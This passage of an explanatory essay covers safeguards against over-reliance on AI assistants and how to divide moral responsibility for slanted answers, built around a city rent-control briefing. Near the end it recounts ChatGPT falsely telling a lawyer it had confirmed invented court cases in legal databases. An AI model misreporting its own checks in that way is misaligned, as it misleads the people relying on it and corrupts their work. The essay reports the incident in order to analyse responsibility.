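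That conclusion is too strong. At the start of each session, before participants used the assistant, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could be due to chance. Participants may have been tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session, and no comparison group did the task without AI. Rani and colleagues also removed the items that the assistant got wrong, so the 21-point gain is what an almost perfect assistant can achieve. In an earlier study of 80 people by the same group, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with AI and returned to 60% on new items without it. Together, the two studies give good evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes from the assistant, but only weak evidence that their own skill declined.

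Valdemar Danry told MIT News that assistants that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" help people learn. The study tested only one assistant, so it did not compare the two kinds directly. A language model labelled what the assistant did in each conversation, and the researchers correlated these labels with people's accuracy on fake items. Guided questions correlated with higher accuracy afterwards (r = 0.29) and, more weakly, with lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18). But asking people how confident they were correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42). The researchers examined 21 strategies, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. Danry also acknowledges a trade-off, because asking questions makes conversations slower.

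### Sources and checking tools

Deployers can display sources next to an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already distrusted the answers.

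Other experiments had better results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Forty-five participants wrote that they did not follow the assistant's answer when the sources contradicted it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations linked each claim to the steps of the data analysis behind it. These citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Showing people the computer code did less to make them doubt incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read.

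Effort seems to explain much of the difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The results of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this pattern. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, tasks in which an explanation makes a suggestion easy to check. Partial explanations led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions, and full explanations worked even better.

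Checking what a slanted answer left out takes about as much effort as researching the question. Sources may even discourage people from checking. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026), people were less likely to verify AI search results that came with highly credible sources, and prompts to verify did not make them more likely to do so.

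Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small warning icon, required others to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and let others choose whether to click. The icon alone did not make the false answers less credible, but clicking a button did. Nearly half of those who had a choice checked the answer. Clicking takes little time, but the button has to lead to a reliable check. Liao and Sundar could provide one because they knew the answers were false. A deployer whose software could reliably detect such errors could correct the answers before anyone saw them.

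### Disclosing an assistant's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a disclosure about values rather than errors. The study had 149 participants, about half in India and half in the United States. They wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested the next words. Earlier research had found that such suggestions make Indian users' writing more Western.

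Before writing, three of the four groups saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The chart showed, for example, how GPT-4o ranked family, work and religion. One group saw only the chart. Another first answered the same questions about themselves. The third group did this too, and also saw their own answers next to the AI's.

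The AI's share of the text was 36% without a chart and 24% among people who saw only the chart. The other two groups had smaller reductions that were not statistically significant, and the average relative reduction across all three groups was 20%. The share of suggestions that people accepted fell from 8.7% to between 6.5% and 7.7%, but this drop could also be due to chance. The chart-only reduction, the one significant result, is less certain than it looks because the test treated each person's two texts as independent.

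Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart. The chart may have encouraged people to write in their own voice, but the experiment does not show that they recognised a slant or removed it. It also can't show whether they lost anything useful, since the suggestions were neither right nor wrong. The chart at least takes little effort to use, because users read it once and then write without interruption.

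### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they have to think before accepting an answer, typically by making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor might have to pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people who received AI advice. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the advice, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

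*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the housing employee's task. An AI drafted texts for 214 people and showed them its plan for each one. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a step were different, and some about both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a deployer that relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective design, as it would have in the 2021 experiment.

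*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with biased AI advice, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the advice caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing people to answer first may also make them cling to a wrong answer when the AI is right. The time it takes depends on the task. Choosing an option takes seconds, but if the employee had to outline her briefing before asking the assistant, she would lose much of the time she hoped to save. However, she might think of the tenants before the assistant's outline directed her attention to repairs and building projects.

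### Incentives and review at work

Employers can reward accuracy and tell people whether they were right. This combination doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants overrode wrong advice. Money alone seems to help less. In one of the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, it did not significantly reduce the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Feedback requires a known right answer, and nobody can tell the employee what the correct emphasis would have been.

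Requiring staff to review everything an AI produces can backfire. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using the AI's results because reconciling them with their own was too burdensome. A reviewer who sees a biased recommendation may also follow it, as people did in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

An employer can limit these drawbacks by applying a strict rule only to important documents. The city could require every council briefing to include a list of who gains and who loses from the policy, which the author writes before consulting the assistant. This would take a few minutes per briefing and would not depend on anyone noticing a slant. The rule is a form of cognitive forcing meant to catch omissions, but no experiment has tested it in a workplace.

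### What users can do alone

Users can consult other sources on their own, but every answer takes time to check. If a check takes two minutes and the assistant is wrong once in 50 answers, a user who checks everything spends 100 minutes for each error she might find. Choosing what to check is difficult because 88% of the statements in information searches contained claims worth checking, according to research cited by Yazan and colleagues.

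Checking can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. In their own experiment, the number of ordinary websites participants visited did not predict accuracy.

Knowing more about chatbots looks more promising. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who were more familiar with AI and chatbot concepts answered more accurately, and when it was right, they did not do significantly worse. This is only a correlation, since participants received no training on chatbots. The questions were also factual, and someone who knows that chatbots invent facts may still not consider what a true answer leaves out.

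### Which party can do most at least cost

| Safeguard | Who applies it | Cost in time | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Tested on slant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer tone | Developer | None | Less credible | May be less credible too | No |
| Precise description | Developer | About five words | Accepted less | Unchanged | No |
| Hedges based on the model's uncertainty | Developer | A few words | Accepted slightly less | Accepted much less | No |
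| Withholding some advice | Developer | Users decide alone | Not tested | Depends on the user | No |
| Asking questions | Developer | Slower conversations | Not tested | May be used less at first | No |
| Sources | Deployer | Reading time | Accepted less if sources are easy to check | Accepted more | No |
| Checking button | Deployer | A click and a short read | Less credible after a click | Not tested | No |
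| Chart of values | Deployer | One chart | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly |
| Cognitive forcing | Deployer, employer or user | Seconds to minutes per task | Accepted less | May be accepted less | Yes, without success |
| Pay with feedback | Employer | Scoring each answer | Overridden twice as often | Accepted slightly more | No |
| Checking websites | User | Minutes per answer | No clear gain | No clear gain | No |

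For factual errors, developers can probably reduce over-reliance the most for the least effort. A developer changes the model's style once, which reaches every user and adds only a few words per answer, while employers have to spend staff time on each document and users have to spend their own on each answer. The best evidence for this is the puzzle experiment, in which people knew what they had asked for and could easily spot a mismatch. Where users don't have such knowledge, a deployer's sources or checking tools may do more, provided that they are quick to use.

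No party has a proven way to make users resist a slanted answer. The easiest remedy is to remove the slant before it reaches users. Developers can do this when the slant comes from training, and deployers can when it comes from the system prompt or the documents. With either correction, the employee would not have had to notice that the tenants were missing.

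## Whether anyone is responsible, and how shares can be measured

When safeguards fail, tenants who learn that the council spent its meeting on the side effects of rent control may want to know who is responsible. Most philosophers think people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a vial that somebody else mislabelled lacks knowledge. Neither excuse works for people who were negligent, such as a driver who skipped the last three inspections.

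Nobody involved in the briefing clearly meets both conditions. The developer trained the model but never saw the employee's question. The deployer wrote instructions without knowing exactly how they would affect the model's answers. The employee controlled the briefing but did not know how the assistant had chosen its arguments. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same pattern in hospitals, where the developer never sees the patient, the clinician may not understand how the model reached its recommendation, and the hospital that bought the system may lack the expertise to evaluate it.

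### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued in 2004 that learning machines would make such cases common. With an ordinary machine, Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap*, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and operators who use it accordingly accept responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. His argument that learning machines are different has five steps:

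1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict it.
2. Manufacturers lose this control when a machine learns. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read like lines of code. If it also learns while in use, its behaviour depends on situations the manufacturer never encounters, and it has to make mistakes in order to improve.
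3. Operators often can't make up for this by supervising the machine, because it has more information than they do or works too fast. If an expert could check every output, nobody would need the machine.
4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. Learning machines will therefore cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

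A slanted answer seems to fit the argument well. Nobody at the developer wrote the four paragraphs on drawbacks or decided that there should be four. Krook (2026) argues similarly in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that neither the developer nor the user who prompts an AI agent can predict what it will do on the user's behalf. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, apply Matthias's argument to people who consult chatbots about their health, money or relationships. These users feel they have an adviser, but responsibility for the advice is spread across designers, service providers, regulators and the users themselves.

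Matthias's argument is weaker for the rent-control answer than it first appears. An ordinary assistant's weights do not change during a conversation, so the developer can test the same model that users will get. In the IssueBench tests, models often leaned the same way on an issue across many different requests, which makes a lean predictable even if individual sentences are not. The employee could also supervise the assistant, because there was time to read the answer and see how little space the tenants got. If the deployer had told the assistant to stress drawbacks, there would be no responsibility gap, because the deployer would have intended the slant. The argument works best when the slant comes from training that nobody designed to produce it, or from documents that happened to be in the city's files.

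Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that society has to take on big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule" to close the gap. This is a different problem from unpredictability, because a powerful company may escape responsibility for harm it could easily have foreseen.

### When a chatbot makes a statement

People who make a statement commit themselves to its truth, and their listeners can demand a correction or an apology if it is false. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* stresses that speakers owe this commitment to their listeners in particular. For example, someone who wrongly tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes an apology to that friend, not to everyone in town.

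Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that takes about a year to adapt to its owner. It tells its owner in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, but that is the time in Hong Kong. Several philosophers hold that a chatbot is a proxy through which a company or another person speaks. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he thinks the view fails for most of what Alexa produces, because no engineer controls those sentences and Amazon sold the device with a warning that it would make mistakes while learning. The owner therefore seems entitled to an apology that nobody owes. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the concept of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots make no statements and that there are no words for what they do.

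Löhr gives too much weight to the warning. Even if a travel agency tells customers that its staff are still learning, it must correct a wrong departure time. Löhr himself says Amazon would become responsible if the errors continued for months, so the question is how many errors a warning can excuse.

The rent-control answer raises another difficulty. Every statement in it is true, so whoever counts as the speaker has kept the commitment to truth. The employee would complain that the answer left out most of the tenants' side, but this is a valid complaint only if the speaker had a duty to give balanced advice, which a consultant may have but a stranger at a bus stop does not.

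In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) examine when a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting a claim means committing to defend it and act on it. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire, but doesn't know that this is a reason to leave, does not really mean it. On this view, a machine cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it produces, and its output has value as evidence only if a person vouches for it.

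That sounds too strong, since a thermometer asserts nothing and still gives people a reason to put on a coat. Sparrow and Flenady reply with Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. People who know the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, but the inference is theirs and they must answer for it. With most machines, a designer, manufacturer or regulator has already vouched for the output, so users don't notice that they are relying on a person.

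Sparrow and Flenady leave it to the community to decide who may vouch for a machine. Usually, it should be someone with a record of sound judgment who can tell whether the machine is working properly. That person need not always be able to explain the machine's inner workings, because long observation of its reliability may be enough. But the community may later decide it was wrong to accept such assurances, so Sparrow and Flenady think the gap can only be "plastered over".

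The employee vouched for the briefing when she gave it to the council, perhaps without thinking of it that way. She was in a position to vouch for the two figures she had checked. But she could cite no track record of the assistant giving balanced answers, so to vouch for the briefing's balance she would have had to consider for herself what tenants might say. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for claims they were in no position to vouch for. This danger is close to the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure.

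### Foreseeing a kind of harm

One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible without foreseeing exactly what will happen. A brewery can't predict which bottle will burst, but it knows that some will if the glass is too thin. Matthias rejects such statistical knowledge. He writes that the fact that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That responsibility requires only knowing what kind of harm the lifts can cause.

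OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests for political bias, so they know that some answers are biased. A developer that knows this can be at fault for releasing a model without reasonable precautions, even if it never considered bias on a specific topic such as rent control. But this doesn't show that a developer is to blame for a biased answer that occurs despite such precautions.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can be responsible even without fault. He defines responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify her conduct. In his view, a person is responsible if she caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that type. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to call the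 death bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took every care.

Kiener applies this to self-driving vehicles, whose software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed to an accident. He sees an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap, and the difficulty is how to deal with so many. His view is controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the lorry driver is not answerable because the accident does not reflect his judgment. Still, Kiener's account suits the council's situation, since residents may care more about learning how the tenants were left out of the briefing than about finding someone to punish. The account does not settle how much each contributor must answer for.

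### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four gaps, which the rent-control case can illustrate:

| Gap | What is missing | Rent-control example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Nobody intended or foresaw the slant |
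| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | The employee can't say why her briefing dwells on repairs |
| Public accountability | The explanation that officials owe the public | The council can't find out what instructions the assistant had |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | The developer's engineers look for false statements and never think about emphasis |

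Closing one of these gaps does not necessarily close the others. A court could order the deployer to pay compensation even if the council still did not know how the answer came about. The deployer could also publish its system prompt and document list, which would help the council explain the briefing even if nobody deserved blame.

The public accountability gap fits the case especially well. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems move discretion from the officials who deal with citizens to software engineers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. They cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. A city official can explain to the council why she put something in a briefing, but if a vendor's instructions shaped that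 choice, she may not know there is any influence to explain.

Bureaucracies and companies faced the "problem of many hands" long before machines could learn. In such cases, so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them has enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI adds more contributors and makes their contributions harder to trace. In the rent-control case, the contributors include the people who wrote the training texts, the workers who compared answers, whoever wrote the system prompt, the clerk who uploaded the landlords' submissions, and the employee.

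The contributors may also have no dealings with the people they harm. *Find the Gap* (2024) argues that those who work on autonomous systems rarely have roles that make them answerable to the people affected. Tenants can vote against a councillor, for example, but they have no relationship with a developer who sells to the deployer.

### Taking on responsibility in advance

An organisation can settle some of these questions before anything goes wrong. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes that, before using a model, a hospital assign an owner to each of six tasks, including making sure the model is safe for its purpose, having a qualified person check its output, and deciding how to catch errors. The city could similarly name someone to choose the assistant's documents and test its answers on contested policies. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*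 (2026) supports this approach, tracing responsibility gaps to how organisations delegate tasks rather than to the technology's complexity.

Naming an owner works only if that person is able to take responsibility. According to *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025), at least one person needs both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. A city officer who can't read the system prompt or change the documents has neither, and would be a scapegoat. Appointing an owner today also can't determine who was responsible for last month's briefing.

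### Doubts that there is a gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the debate into those who deny that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them but are not very concerned, and those who find them worrying. Tigard (2020) is in the first group, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no gap that needs bridging. According to Löhr, Tigard and other sceptics regard the standard examples as mere accidents. If a lift works as advertised and someone misses a meeting, perhaps nobody should look for a culprit. Löhr replies that a false statement can't be a mere accident, because making a statement means taking on a commitment. Christian List denies the gap for another reason. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, he holds that some AI systems might themselves be responsible, as organisations can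 be.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms, but think this can be tolerable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. In their view, society may accept a risky technology if it reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, whereas the dispute about AI is largely about what the reasonable precautions are. The problem is worse for slanted answers, because people must agree on what counts as a failure before they can set a maximum failure rate.

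In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because leaving a painful choice to a machine may relieve people of a burden. But residents elect a council to decide whether fewer evictions are worth having fewer new flats, and to answer for that decision, so they gain nothing if an assistant biases it without the council's knowledge.

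These objections make it doubtful that nobody is responsible for slanted answers. Usually several people could have done something, and the harder task is to divide responsibility among them.

### Six tests that disagree

People who want to divide responsibility for a harm can ask who caused it, who could have foreseen it, who could have prevented it, whose role included guarding against it, who benefited from the activity, or who could have prevented it most cheaply. The table applies these tests to a version of the rent-control case in which the slant came from training and the deployer's instructions were neutral.

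| Test | Most responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Developer and employee | The slant arose in training, and she passed it on |
| Foreseeability | Developer | It knows from its tests that some answers lean |
| Ability to prevent | All three | Each could have changed the answer or the briefing |
| Role | Employee | Her job was to inform the council |
| Benefit | Developer and deployer | Both earn money from the assistant |
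| Cheapest prevention | Developer or employee | It depends on how many briefings count |

If the slant came from the system prompt instead, the deployer would take the developer's place in the assessment of causation, foreseeability and who could most easily have prevented it. The employee's role would be the same.

Each test has a weakness when used alone. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its responsibility by not testing for bias, so foreseeability has to include what a party should have known. The ability to prevent harm is too broad a test. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) argues that responsibility can stem from any control or influence over the events that led to the harm, which might make the employee's manager responsible, along with anyone who could have sent the city a submission on the tenants' behalf. A test of role can narrow the list,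 and Kiener combines it with causation to do this. A company's benefit is a better reason to make it help repair the damage than to blame it, since a careful deployer earns the same fee as a careless one.

The easiest way to prevent harm depends on its scale. Asking the assistant for the tenants' arguments would have taken the employee about a minute, far less than correcting a model. But if the same lean affects 100,000 briefings, asking every time would take about 1,700 hours, and one correction by the developer might be less work. Comparing effort this way helps decide who should act next time, but it is little help in deciding who deserves blame for the last briefing, because the party with the easiest remedy may have had no reason to think one was necessary.

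### Putting a number on causal contribution

People usually test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. This fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody's vote helped to cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a broader definition, on which a vote is a cause if it would have been decisive in suitably changed circumstances. They then count the changes:

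degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor in question. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes scores 1, because changing any one of them would reverse the result.

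Suppose the model's training and the deployer's system prompt would each have been enough to slant the rent-control answer. Correcting only one of them would have made no difference. Each factor becomes decisive only after one other change, correcting the other factor, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

Now suppose that the slant came from training alone. It reached the council only because the developer did not run a proper test and the employee did not check for missing arguments. Either safeguard would have stopped it without any other change, so *k* is 0 and each failure scores 1.

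The two situations can also occur together, and other sources of slant may be present. These are the scores of the factors named in each row:

| Situation | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Training and prompt would each have sufficed | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Developer's test and employee's check both had to fail | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Training and prompt would each have sufficed, and employee's check had to fail | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2 |
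| Training, prompt and documents would each have sufficed | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |

The scores need not add up to 1, because each measures how close one factor came to deciding the outcome, and several factors can be decisive at once. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes has a score of 1, for a total of 6. By contrast, when a court divides fault by percentage, the shares must add up to 100.

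Under Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, one party's score can fall because of another's misconduct. If training alone slants the answer, training scores 1. If the deployer adds a prompt that would have slanted it by itself, the score for training drops to 1/2, although the developer has done nothing differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American law often refuses to reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility merely because another also caused the injury.

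The scores also depend on how the analyst describes the case. If the training text and the later training on human preferences would each have slanted the answer, counting them separately lowers the prompt's score from 1/2 to 1/3. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A model that records only who threw gives each of them 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit gives Billy 0, and gives Suzy 1 or 1/2 depending on whether the analyst is allowed to imagine Billy's accurate throw missing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since this influences what people regard as a cause.

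Despite these complications, the formula matches everyday judgments fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments with a game in which groups counted triangles. A version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assigned responsibility to individual players better than either a test of whether each player had made the difference or a measure of how far off each player's count was.

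### Why the score is not a measure of blame

In the third row of the table, the employee's failure to check scores twice as high as the deployer's prompt. It would still score twice as high if the deployer had deliberately written the prompt to favour landlords and the employee had acted in good faith. The formula doesn't account for intentions or for what else each party could have done. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

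They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she believes before she acts. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which one. The man with the loaded rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each man believes all the rifles are equally likely to be the loaded one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

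A party's degree of blame for the briefing is the average of its scores in the possible situations, weighted by how likely the party thinks each situation is. Suppose the deployer writes a slanted prompt, expects nobody to correct the answer, and thinks there is an even chance that the model would have slanted it anyway. The deployer's score is 1 if the model would have been balanced without the prompt and 1/2 if it would have been slanted anyway, so the deployer's degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. If the employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the answer is slanted in a way she could correct, her degree of blame for not checking is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

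This measure still leaves out motives, and it assigns little blame to a careless person who never suspected anything. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow a calculation based on what the person should have believed. In their example, a doctor does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 based on his own beliefs, but it is high if he should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. If four paragraphs of drawbacks should have made the employee put the chance of a slant at 60%, her degree of blame rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The formula can't determine which figure is right, because that depends on how much care she owed the council.

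## What users, developers and deployers each owe

How much blame the employee deserves for the briefing depends on how much care she owed the council. The developer and the deployer also owed some care, and each of the three has an excuse for shifting blame to the others. The developer warned users to check the model's answers, the deployer did not train the model, and the employee saw nothing wrong with the answer.

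### Judging a source that is not a person

Users are the last people who can stop a slanted answer, so the case against them depends on whether they have any good way of judging one. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five ways in which people decide whether to believe what they read online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them:

- People trust established authorities. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk but no model of the things they talk about.
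- People trust writers who sound like experts, since someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A chatbot can imitate the style and still get the physics wrong.
- People reject absurd claims and accept plausible ones. Rejecting absurd claims works with chatbots too. But people usually signal whether a plausible claim is a fact or a guess, and a chatbot's tone is no guide to this.
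- People test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. A chatbot can be right about one topic and wrong about the next.
- People look for agreement between sources. Asking several chatbots adds little, and someone who consults other kinds of sources may not need the chatbot.

In one of Magnus's examples, ChatGPT gave a fairly good explanation of the argument from inductive risk, which is well known in the philosophy of science. But it gave poor answers about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, once naming Karl Popper as one of its three namesakes. A reader who knew only about inductive risk would have had good reason to trust the answers about the thesis.

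That example dates from 2023 or earlier, and many assistants now search the web before they answer. Magnus's claim about authority is also open to doubt. Researchers trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found that it formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a general chatbot has also learned from many other texts, any of which may affect its next move. But people can rely on a source without knowing how it works if it has a good record on questions like theirs. Magnus objects that no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability because it varies with the model, topic and wording, but that is a good reason to measure it separately for each kind of question.

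The employee used one of the five methods when she tested the assistant on two figures. This was a sensible way to check its figures, but not its choice of arguments. Asking a second assistant might not have helped either, since models from different companies often share the same biases. Adapting a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins, Magnus says people should trust a chatbot only for a reason they can explain clearly. The employee had such a reason for the two figures but not for the outline.

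### What a careful user does

Nobody can understand the grounds for everything they believe, and people reasonably rely on doctors and train timetables. A more realistic duty is to understand the grounds for claims within one's competence and to consider whether the sources of other claims are reliable. The employee may be unable to assess a study of rent caps and new building, but she works in a housing department, so she knows that landlords and tenants want different things and can see when an answer contains little about one of them.

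How people ask also matters. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, distinguish two ways of using a chatbot. Some users treat it as an authority that produces knowledge on request. Others give it evidence, or have it retrieve evidence from sources they can inspect, and use it to organise and explain that evidence. Germani and Spitale favour the second way and propose five principles for it:

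1. Allow for the possibility that your own assumptions are wrong.
2. Ask the model to say what is uncertain or disputed.
3. Ask what each claim rests on, and check the original sources.
4. Don't use framing to create a false appearance of expertise or evidence.
5. Give the model tasks that suit it, and leave fact-checking, value judgments and important decisions to people.

One of Germani and Spitale's examples is a request for an "objective analysis demonstrating why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion". The user has already chosen the conclusion and wants it to look like a finding. A better prompt would ask for the best evidence and arguments on different sides, and for what remains uncertain. Germani and Spitale call it "epistemic deception" to get a chatbot to confirm a belief and then present the result as objective analysis, whether or not the person consciously intends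 to deceive. That is too harsh on people who don't realise their question was leading. They may be careless, but deception normally requires an intention to mislead.

By these principles, the employee did fairly well. She asked a neutral question and checked some of the facts. Her main mistake was not asking for the best arguments on each side, which Germani and Spitale recommend even to people who know little about a subject. The strongest argument for holding her responsible is that this follow-up question would have taken about a minute and required no expertise in economics or AI, and her job gave her a reason to ask it.

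However, Germani and Spitale did not test whether such prompts make answers more balanced. They also accept that no prompt can fully make up for training data that underrepresents some perspectives. If the model has learned mostly weak versions of the tenants' arguments, it may present those as the best ones.

### How far a user's duty goes

The writing experiments showed that most users don't notice a slant or its effect on them, so it seems unfair to blame them for missing it. But that excuse is weaker when the slant is easier to spot. A few loaded words in a suggested sentence are hard to notice, while anyone who thinks to compare lengths can see that an answer gives one side four paragraphs and the other a sentence.

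Checking also takes time, and a duty to check everything would remove most of the reason for using an assistant. Magnus explains that editing a chatbot's draft is more work than it seems. People who edit their own drafts remember which claims they looked up and which they guessed. They have no such memory of a chatbot's draft, so they have to either believe each claim or check it. A reasonable duty therefore has to be selective, requiring more care when more depends on the answer.

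People who know little about how chatbots find and select information may ask for sources and still fail to notice that a citation is wrong or that important evidence is missing. Germani and Spitale conclude that when users lack this knowledge, more of the burden falls on the system's design, including how easily people can inspect its sources. If users' duties depend on their abilities, companies that offer assistants to everyone owe the most to users who have trouble checking the answers themselves.

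A user's duty also depends on what she does with the answer. If she asked about rent control out of curiosity, a slanted answer mainly affects her own views, though she may later vote on them. If she passes it on, it also affects people who never saw the conversation and may not know that a chatbot was involved. She doesn't always have to check the answer before sharing it, since sometimes it is enough to say where it came from. If the employee had written that the outline came from an AI assistant and that she had checked only two figures, the council could have decided how far to rely on it.

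Professionals owe more than laypeople because others rely on their training and can't easily repeat their work. Magnus describes two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, although it had no access to any. The lawyers had little excuse, since they were making claims to a court and could have looked up the cases. The employee was also acting in a professional role, but she could not have looked up the right balance of arguments. Her failure is therefore less serious than theirs, though more serious than that of a tenant who repeats the same answer to a neighbour.

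### Control that continues after release

Voinea, Register and colleagues reject the argument that developers are excused because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Their paper, *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), is about companion chatbots and users who harmed themselves or others. They start from a modest duty of care, which is to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. Then they compare three kinds of creators.

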